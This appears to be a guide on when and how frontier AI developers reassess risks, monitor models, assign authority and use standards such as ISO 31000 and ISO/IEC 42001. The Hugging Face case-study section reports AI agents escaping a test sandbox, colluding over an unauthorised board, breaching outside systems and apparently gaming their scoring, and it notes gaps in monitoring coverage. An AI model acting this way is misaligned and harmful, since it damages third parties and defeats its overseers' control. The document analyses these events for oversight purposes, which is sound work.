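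| First internal use | Staff give the model real work and access to company systems | What could it damage, and who would notice? |
| Release | Strangers can use the model | Do the safeguards hold against people trying to defeat them? |
| New tools or permissions | The same model can reach more | Which earlier conclusions relied on the old limits? |
| Fine-tuning | Further training adds abilities or weakens refusals | Do the old test results still apply? |
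| Weaker safeguards | A filter or refusal no longer blocks some requests | Which risk estimates assumed that it did? |
| New evidence from outside | The model is the same but people know more about it | Would the new method or incident change the result? |

Much of the work can happen before training. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers set the risk tolerance, build the risk models and choose the thresholds before the final training run, and use past trends to predict which safeguards the model will need. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for new risks then have to wait until the model exists. If a company learns after training that it needs six more months of security work, it has a strong commercial reason to decide that its present security is adequate, because an expensive model would otherwise sit idle.

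Developers can easily overlook new tools and weaker safeguards, because neither changes the model. A developer therefore needs to make granting access a trigger for reassessment, for example by requiring engineers to check the risk register before they approve a new permission.

Outside evidence can reveal a fault that has existed for months. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into the Hugging Face platform, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches affected three organisations and that the evaluations dated back to April. A reassessment schedule based on Anthropic's own releases would not have prompted that search. A developer can commit in advance to searching its own logs within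 a week whenever another company reports a serious incident, to check for the same kind of incident.

Reassessment triggers can have the same "boiling frog" problem as risk baselines, because small changes add up without any one of them setting off a trigger. Eight updates that each make a model 10% better at a dangerous task together make it 2.1 times as good, so the developer should compare each new version with the last one it fully assessed, not with the previous version. Anthropic's current policy takes a similar approach, in which the trigger for an extra analysis compares a new public model with all the models whose risks the company has already publicly analysed.

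### The timing rules in force

The companies and lawmakers that have set timing rules schedule different things. An assessor needs both OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices fit the laws in California and the EU. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to companies that have signed it, and SB 53 is California's law on frontier AI. A later section covers their legal force.

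| Rules | Regular schedule | Events that call for more |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | A Risk Report "every 3-6 months"; an outside review of procedure about once a year | Release of a significantly more capable model; "within 30 days of determining" that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "Periodic deeper dives", with no interval | Tests before deployment and during development; a review of the risk categories after significant new information |
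| Google DeepMind, 2025 versions | Tests "regularly", with no interval | A model that may show an exceptional increase in capabilities |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | An updated Model Report "at least every six months" for a company's most capable models; a review of the framework every 12 months | Lighter tests at trigger points; a new update if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A framework review "at least once per year"; summaries of internal-use risk "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" | Publication of material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days |

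Most of these intervals apply to documents rather than to testing. A developer that publishes a report on time every six months could be testing its models every day or relying on old test results. An assessor should therefore ask for the date of the evidence as well as the date of the report.

Anthropic's Risk Report has to be accurate as of a "coverage date", which may be up to 30 days before publication. If the next report appears six months later, readers will by then be relying on information up to seven months old. Anthropic adopted this arrangement in July so that staff would not have to add very recent developments at short notice, which is reasonable for a long document. The extra analyses of individual models are meant to keep readers informed between reports.

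For an internal model, though, the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. Its policy sets no deadline for that determination, and the model may be in use throughout. If Anthropic started using such a model between two reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable. This review can improve later decisions but can't undo any harm the model has already caused.

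The EU code links light and full assessments most clearly. A company defines trigger points based on factors such as time, computing power used in training, stage of development, user access or the tools a model can use. At each point it runs lighter tests, such as automated ones. It then combines the results with findings from monitoring and serious incidents, and widens or deepens the assessment if the combined evidence warrants it. The company must do a full assessment before release regardless of these results.

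Companies that signed the code must also update the Model Report, the document that justifies a model's release to the EU's AI Office, when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. New tools, further training and serious incidents can all be grounds. If the company is deliberately making such a change, it must finish the update before customers get the changed model. Among other exceptions, the six-monthly update is not required for a model that has not changed since the last report. An unchanged model can still become more dangerous as attackers learn to use it, and protection then depends on the company noticing the increased risk.

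SB 53 is unusual in setting a schedule for reporting on the risks of developers' internal use of their models. A developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every quarter, or on another "reasonable schedule" it proposes. On a narrow reading, a developer that made no assessment in a quarter would have nothing to summarise, so an assessor should check whether the developer's framework commits it to making these assessments.

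Two companies, including Google DeepMind, have loosened their numerical intervals. In May 2024 DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By 2025 it had replaced these intervals with regular testing and an "alert threshold", which should warn the company that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next test.

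Anthropic also used to have a three-month interval. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It had found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. This is a fair reason, since a hurried test that misses an ability is worse than a good one a few weeks later. But the company doubled the interval in response to a three-day delay, and whether six months is safe depends on how close the models were to the threshold.

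### How long a developer can wait

A short calculation gives an upper limit on the interval. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every D months, and that at the last test the model stood a factor k below the threshold. If k is 4, for example, the measure has to double twice to get there. In general:

longest safe interval = D × log2(k)

log2(k) is the number of doublings between the model and the threshold. If D is 4 months, a six-month interval covers one and a half doublings, so the developer needs a margin of about 2.8. A year covers three doublings and needs a margin of 8. If a developer tests once a year and finds its model at half the threshold, the model or its successor could be past the threshold for eight months without anyone knowing.

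The result depends heavily on D. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later calculated 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, on which a model has to succeed 80% of the time. The longest safe interval for each margin, in months, is:

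| Margin | D = 3 months | D = 4 months | D = 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 2.8 | 4.5 | 6 | About 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| 8 | 9 | 12 | 19.5 |

A developer that assumed the slow trend when the fast one was right would test less than half as often as necessary. Developers should therefore use the fastest trend that recent data reasonably support.

The formula gives the time until a model reaches the threshold, but the developer needs to know earlier, because running a full assessment and strengthening the safeguards take time. If the two take L months in total, the interval becomes D × log2(k) − L. With a margin of 4, a doubling time of four months and three months of work, the safe interval falls from eight months to five.

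The same reasoning can set an alert level. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, the developer tests every three months, and it needs another three months to prepare. Those six months are one and a half doublings, so it should start preparing when a model reaches 40 ÷ 2.8, or about 14 hours. If it waited until a model reached 30 hours, it would have less than two months before the threshold.

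A test that underestimates a model's ability overstates the margin. If a model appears to be a factor of 4 below the threshold but the testers drew out only half its ability, the true margin is 2 and the safe interval halves. Anthropic disclosed that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. A developer can allow for such errors by dividing its measured margin by a safety factor before calculating the interval.

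### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes smooth growth, but a developer's models improve in jumps. A released model may stay the same for four months before the developer replaces it with one three times as good. Scheduled reassessments are therefore a backup for changes that no trigger detects, and a new model needs testing however recently the developer tested the old one.

The measure must also be able to double. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark can't double its score, and going from 90% to 95% may take more progress than going from 40% to 60%. Time horizons and effective compute avoid this problem but measure the danger less directly. A model that can complete longer programming tasks isn't necessarily better at growing a virus, and doubling the time horizon may raise the risk by much more or much less than a factor of two. The developer still needs a risk model to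 connect these measures to the danger.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to establish a buffer. Its first policy combined a sixfold buffer in effective compute with a new test at every fourfold increase, so in principle a test would always come before the threshold. But the company had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and it decided that evaluation science could not yet support confident predictions of the right buffer size. It relied instead on observation and rough forecasts, and dropped the fixed buffer in 2024.

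The most capable models may exceed what current tests can measure. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks because too few of those tasks are that long, so it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. If a developer's threshold were 40 hours, a result of "at least 16" would mean that the model was at most a factor of 2.5 below the threshold and might already have reached it. The developer could not set a reassessment interval from that result. It would have to find harder tasks, or treat the threshold as reached until it had some.

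### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the harm becomes possible, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. OpenAI's framework has one of each for AI that improves itself without human help, which it classes as a Critical capability. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), sustained "for several months". If several months means three, OpenAI's models would have advanced by about three generations before the lagging indicator was met.

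A developer shouldn't base its reassessment schedule on a lagging indicator, though one can still show that the leading indicator failed. Better early signs for this risk might include the share of research tasks that agents finish without help, or how often staff accept an agent's work unchanged. The developer can measure both every week with little effort.

An indicator needs a stated level and a stated response. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cybersecurity level for Astra. From that day it extended monitoring, previously required only for training and evaluations, to all use of Astra with tools. After further tests, it confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation before extending monitoring, it would have worked with a Critical model under the weaker rules for those 25 days.

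A developer that acts on suspicion will respond to some false alarms. If it pauses work at every ambiguous result, its staff will look for ways to avoid producing such results. A graded response helps, with closer monitoring when the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, and full safeguards when it has evidence that the model has. For a capability that could cause a catastrophe within days, the developer should apply the full safeguards as soon as it can't rule out a crossing.

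### Monitoring between assessments

Monitoring has to find a few dangerous events among many harmless ones. Suppose a developer's models handle a million sessions a day, ten of which are dangerous, and a monitor detects 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The monitor will produce about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real. Staff who find that 99% of alerts are false will soon stop reading them carefully.

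A second stage can solve much of this problem. If a slower, more expensive monitor reviews the 1,009 alerts, dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 19 alerts remain and nearly half are real. However, the system misses slightly more of the dangerous sessions.

OpenAI built its monitoring in stages of this kind after the Hugging Face incident. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a large amount, and a company under pressure might be tempted to monitor only a sample.

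The sensitivity analysis described earlier shows which inputs to a risk estimate the developer should watch after release. Besides how often users get past the safeguards, the developer could track how many accounts it closes for attempted misuse and which tools customers connect to the model. It should state in advance the threshold for each at which it will reopen the assessment.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, its assessment before release has to cover the whole time people will use the model. Suppose better tools and techniques every year double what people can achieve with the same weights. To cover three years, the developer would need an eightfold margin.

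### Incidents and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an agent leaving its permitted environment without doing damage. Near misses are especially useful for monitoring catastrophic risk because they happen often enough for developers to count them.

A developer can check its estimates against the failures it observes, including those that harm nobody. For example, it might expect one containment failure a year but see three in the first six months. If failures occurred independently at the expected rate, the chance of three or more in half a year would be about 1.4%. The developer should conclude that its estimate was probably too low and reopen every assessment that relied on it.

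A count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many opportunities there were and how an incident is defined. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations in a lawsuit. Even if a court accepts all 80, the number could come from a careless company or from one that runs a great many agents and records every lapse.

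An assessor shouldn't reward a low count of near misses by itself, because a developer that recorded nothing would have a count of zero. The assessor learns more by picking a few near misses and asking what the company changed after each. OpenAI's guidelines for training have a separate part on investigating misalignment incidents, alongside technical safeguards and operating practices.

### Who may stop the work

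An indicator is of little use if the person who sees it has to find a senior manager before anyone can act. ISO 31000 has no rule on this, so developers have to write their own.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly makes a pause the default when the teams are uncertain. However, "expected to" is weaker than "must", and an assessor could ask to see how often teams continued past the 30 minutes without establishing that the alarm was false.

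Software can also stop a research job. The OpenAI system described in the previous section does this by cutting off a model's output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an identity number, which the system checks whenever the job requests output from a model. To stop a job, a monitor sends that number to the system, which then refuses the job's further requests. If every stage takes its full time, the last output comes about an hour after the monitoring detects a problem.

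Anthropic's policy has no comparable timetable for stopping work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. That works for decisions made every few months, but a developer also needs someone on duty who is allowed to stop the work alone if an alarm goes off at night. Restarting should require more authority than stopping, because restarting by mistake could kill people, which is worse than losing money to an unnecessary pause.

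### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests for the test. The agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

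The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

METR investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test would score them.

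OpenAI found that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated on staff use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted the escaped model was not monitored at all.

A schedule built around releases would have missed most of the points at which the risk changed:

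| Assessment point | Situation in July | Why a release schedule misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use | A more capable model was already acting as an agent | No release was due |
| Weaker safeguards | The company had reduced the models' refusals | A release test covers the version customers will get |
| Tools and permissions | The agents could run code and act for long periods | Access for a test isn't part of the product |
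| Scale | About 1,200 agents ran together | Release tests usually examine one model at a time |
| Monitoring coverage | Some runs with tools had no monitoring | Nobody is launching anything that would prompt a check |

The interval formula would not have helped either, because the danger came from how the company set up the test, not from the models' abilities drifting past a threshold between two tests. The company would have needed to assess the test before it began.

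OpenAI's framework provided for tests during development as well as at release, but it also shows how a badly worded trigger can fail. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute from February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Outside experts claimed that reaching this level should have triggered extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated.

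The framework supports both readings. OpenAI uses the words "in conjunction with" when it describes the risk, but its list of safeguards requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment without repeating the condition. On OpenAI's reading, the trigger also depends on an ability that the framework places among its "research categories", which include capabilities nobody can yet measure rigorously. Fortune notes that the agents in July reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet the condition. If so, OpenAI learned that its models had reached the trigger only after the event it was meant to prevent.

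OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even if people had taken another half hour to respond, they would have had more than a day to stop the agents.

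The replay is weak evidence because OpenAI designed the new system after studying this incident and knew what it should find. The separate escape in September is a better test, since nobody had planned it. The monitoring flagged that breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. One success doesn't show how often the system would miss an escape, particularly one by a model that had learned to avoid attention.

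OpenAI has since closed part of the gap in its schedule by requiring an approved safety case for every research job in which models act as agents. This adds an assessment immediately before a test like the one in July. However, its researchers may start a very large number of these jobs, and approvals given in large numbers tend to become routine. An assessor could ask how many applications OpenAI has refused and how many jobs went ahead under an approval written for a different model.

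## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

A developer that requires approval for every agent job needs people with the authority to refuse a job. ISO 31000 covers that authority in clauses 5.2 to 5.4. Top management is accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies, such as a board of directors, are accountable for overseeing risk management. An oversight body's usual duties include understanding the organisation's risks and ensuring that the systems for managing them work.

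A chief executive who decides to release a model is managing risk, while a board that examines the decision and can overturn it is overseeing that work. If the board helps plan the release, nobody is left to judge the plan. But ISO 31000 does not require managers and overseers to be different people. It also refers to oversight bodies only "where applicable", so a company without one could still claim to follow the guidance.

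Below the top level, ISO recommends naming risk owners who have both accountability and authority. If the manager of the coding agent from the earlier sections has to answer for its mistakes but needs a vice-president's permission to switch it off, the manager has accountability without authority, and getting permission will probably delay the response to an incident. Naming an owner also matters because ISO says that everyone in an organisation is responsible for managing risk. That is reasonable as a statement about culture, but if nobody in particular owns a risk, each person can assume that someone else is dealing with it.

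Risk owners also need resources, which under ISO 31000 include people, skills, tools and training. If a coding agent submits 400 changes in a night and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews will take about 67 hours. An owner with two reviewers can't manage that risk, even if they are formally responsible for it.

### The three lines model

Many companies divide responsibility for managing risk using the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line runs the work and manages its risks. The second line advises and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board, independently of management.

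*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would fill these roles at an AI company. The first line would be the research leads and product managers, under an executive such as the chief technology officer. The second would be the risk and legal teams, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process. Internal audit could test the work of both lines, for example by hiring a red team or looking for ways to get around a policy.

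For the coding agent, the project manager would keep the access filter working. The risk team would question the estimate that reviewers miss only 10% of harmful changes. An internal auditor would then check whether the risk team had ever changed the manager's mind. The board needs the auditor because most of its members work part-time and otherwise depend on the executives to report on their own decisions.

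Critics point out that companies often reward the first line for profit, and that the second line may lack the skill to challenge it or see only what the first line chooses to show. Each line may also be less careful because it relies on the other two. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, 75% said that their organisation followed the model, although the survey left out anyone who didn't know it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. A developer therefore deserves little credit for adopting the model on paper, and more if it can name a release that the second line delayed.

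In 2022, the big technology companies had internal audit teams that often neglected AI's risks to society, and research laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind usually had no internal audit team. Schuett advised companies against giving second-line duties to their safety and policy teams, which rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. That advice is hard for a frontier developer to follow, because most of the people who understand its models well enough to challenge a risk estimate probably work in those teams.

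### Who decides at five developers

The companies' frontier safety frameworks set out who makes the main decisions. Only Anthropic's row describes a 2026 policy, so the other rows need checking against the current versions:

| Company and date | Who decides | Who can block the decision | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only if a comparison with competitors plays a major part | Otherwise receives the decision after approval |
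| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chief executive or a person he designates, advised by an internal safety group | The board, which may reverse it | A committee can review decisions and require reports |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Internal councils that approve response plans | The same councils | No stated role |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The same officers | General oversight, alongside internal audit |
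| Meta, February 2025 | A leadership team | The same team | No stated role |

In three of the five rows, the only people named as able to block a decision are the ones who make it. A board can intervene in any of these decisions using its general powers, but only if it learns about them in time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has both management and oversight duties. The officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, oversees how the company carries out its policy, decides what the policy means and receives reports of breaches. In the three lines model, approving those decisions belongs to the first line and most of the other duties belong to the second. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had a similar overlap, because its AGI Safety Council could approve a response plan and also reviewed how the company carried out the framework.

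Anthropic has some protection against this. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The company also promises regular internal reviews, but its policy doesn't specify who conducts them or require the reviewers to be independent of management, as internal auditors would be.

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and include the former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that, under the company's share registration documents, the Trust can elect and remove the directors who hold a majority of the board's authorised seats but can't dismiss the chief executive. If the Trust objected to a release, it might have to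 replace directors and wait for the new board to act. It therefore has real influence over the company's direction but is poorly suited to stopping an imminent release.

### What ISO says about records

ISO 31000 recommends in clause 6.7 that an organisation document the risk management process and its results and report them "through appropriate mechanisms". The records should help people make decisions and improve risk management. How the organisation creates, keeps and handles them should depend on their use and sensitivity, among other things. Reports should suit their readers and help top management and oversight bodies meet their responsibilities.

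ISO 31000 doesn't specify which fields a record needs, how long to keep it, or whether anyone outside the organization should see it. A developer could therefore keep an excellent risk register without ever showing it to an outsider.

Overseers also need to see the objections to an assessment. When Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report, they send the board and the Trust both the report and the internal feedback on it. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy of the report. A director can therefore learn that an employee thought the evidence was weak, if the employee wrote it down.

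### A risk register entry

The following entry is for the coding agent, which may edit only one repository. The figures continue the invented example from the section on likelihood:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The agent writes code and runs commands without approval for each step |
| Event | A harmful change by the agent enters another team's code |
| Consequence | All customers receive a faulty product |
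| Controls and evidence | Access filter: misread 10 of 500 test links and was switched off in 3% of weeks. Human review: missed 5 of 50 planted changes. Product tests: assumed to catch 90%, based on ordinary bugs. Trial release: caught 8 of the last 10 faults that reached it |
| Estimate | 3 in 1,000 a year, with a range from 1 to 6 in 1,000 |
| Limit | 10 in 1,000 a year |
| Owner | The head of engineering, who can switch the agent off without asking anyone |
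| Triggers | A new model, tool or permission; the filter is off for any reason; review time per change falls by a third |
| Decision | 12 March: continue in one repository until 12 June. By 26 March, put 50 planted changes through the product tests. Suspend the agent if the tests miss more than 10 |
| Dissent | A security engineer expects the tests to miss half of the agent's harmful changes, because the agent writes some of the tests. Her estimate is 15 in 1,000 a year |

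As in a bow tie, the filter and the review should prevent the event, while the tests and the trial release limit its consequences.

The evidence is more useful than the list of controls. Here it shows that the team measured how well three controls work but only assumed a figure for the product tests, and the security engineer disputes that figure.

The low end of the estimate comes from the earlier fault tree and the central figure from the Bayesian network. The high end assumes that reviewers miss 80% of harmful changes in deadline weeks instead of 42%. The team's agreed range is entirely below the limit, but the engineer's estimate is above it, so a register that recorded only the range would have left out the most important disagreement.

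The decision sets up a test of her objection. If she is right, the product tests should miss about 25 of the 50 planted changes. If the team is right, they should miss about five, and the chance of suspending the agent unnecessarily is about 1%. Some objections can't be tested this easily, especially when they concern a catastrophe. The entry should still record the objection, who made it and why the owner went ahead.

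The head of engineering has the authority to own this risk but benefits from the agent's speed, so someone from the risk team should also sign the entry. If the two disagree, the head of engineering's manager should decide.

For any further treatment, ISO recommends a plan that includes the reasons for choosing that treatment, the people accountable, the resources, the performance measures, the dates and the contingencies. In this example, the team would need a contingency plan for finishing its work without the agent.

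### Reporting incidents and concerns

ISO 31000 does not require an organisation to tell outsiders about an incident, and it offers no protection to an employee who reports that a colleague ignored the risk register. Developers and lawmakers have added such requirements and protections. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

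Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously to their choice of several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated. This is sensible, because otherwise management could keep a complaint from the board by dismissing it. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

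A reporting channel works only if people dare to use it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts which side is right. A company can legitimately punish leaks, but clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would make it easier to distinguish a leak from a safety report.

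### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

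Schuett lists three weaknesses of outside audits compared with internal ones. Outsiders may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and an audit usually covers only one point in time. Evaluators who work inside a company for months could largely overcome these weaknesses, depending on what the company lets them see and publish.

Anthropic has given the most access to METR, the non-profit that also measures time horizons. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge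 in public.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, will be paid directly by Anthropic and already runs a joint business group with it, as *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. This seems right, since an evaluator with such business could lose far more than its fee by publishing a harsh report.

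OpenAI's programme began later and is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. ITPro lists their tasks. For example, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

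Altman had promised "employee-like access". The founder of one AI safety research group said only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

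Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That is a fair verdict on the first phase, because an employee is unlikely to raise a concern with an assessor if a company representative has to take part in the conversation.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows what outside reviewers can achieve with good access. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had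 already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An internal team might have reached the same view, but outsiders would probably not have heard about it.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of this arrangement. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An Anthropic co-founder accepted that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said the study began well before the September pledge and was separate from it.

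The founder's second reason is partly persuasive, because publishing a method for faster progress could increase the risk that METR was studying. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement for the most important evidence. Anthropic did let METR disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know which conclusions they can't check.

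## How laws and outside assessors use the standards

An embedded evaluator such as METR forms its own view of a developer's risks, while a certification auditor only checks whether a company's arrangements meet the requirements of a published standard. ISO 31000 contains no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify a company against it. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, does contain requirements, and several frontier developers hold certificates for it.

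### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A management system is the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to run part of its work. CEPA, a policy research centre, says that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in December 2023, requires a company to name who is responsible, assess its risks, record its decisions, track how its systems perform and act when something goes wrong.

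Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. For example, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited Schellman, which issued the certificate that Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025. Google Cloud had announced its own certificate a few weeks earlier (Manfra, 2024). Both certificates predate ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies.

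CEPA also lists Amazon's cloud business, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as holders. A certificate applies only to the activities within its scope, and the companies describe their scopes in different ways:

| Company | Stated scope | What an assessor should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its "AI management system", listed on a page about its commercial products | Does the scope include research and internal use? |
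| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Does it include Google DeepMind's training and testing of models? |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, in its role as AI producer and provider | Does "models" include those not yet released? |

The descriptions come from web pages for customers by Anthropic, Google Cloud (*ISO/IEC 42001*) and OpenAI (*Security & privacy*). The certificates themselves should be more exact, and are worth requesting because company pages can be hard to reconcile. For example, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products fall under six other audit programmes, three for enterprise products and three for government ones, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

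A certificate's scope matters greatly for catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test, and some of the models had not been released. A certificate that covered only a company's products would not have applied to how the company set up that test.

### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks that a management system exists and that people use it. If a developer's procedure requires a risk assessment whenever an agent gets a new permission, the auditor can pick some recent permissions and ask for their assessments. If one is missing, the company has failed to follow its own procedure. If all the assessments exist but use a poor estimate of how often reviewers miss harmful changes, the company may well pass. Google Cloud notes that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls.

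Auditors also work from samples. If a developer granted 400 permissions in a year and skipped the assessment for 20 of them, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have about a 35% chance of finding nothing wrong. EY CertifyPoint certified Google's quality management system against a different standard. It wrote on the certificate that, because of these limits, the certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation.

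Anthropic describes its certificate as independent validation that it has "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". An audit can support most of that claim, but "comprehensive" overstates what the standard covers, because ISO and IEC wrote it with narrow AI in mind. The certificate still has some value, because a company with no procedures, or with procedures that nobody follows, would probably struggle to get one.

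A developer can therefore make some claims about the standards and not others:

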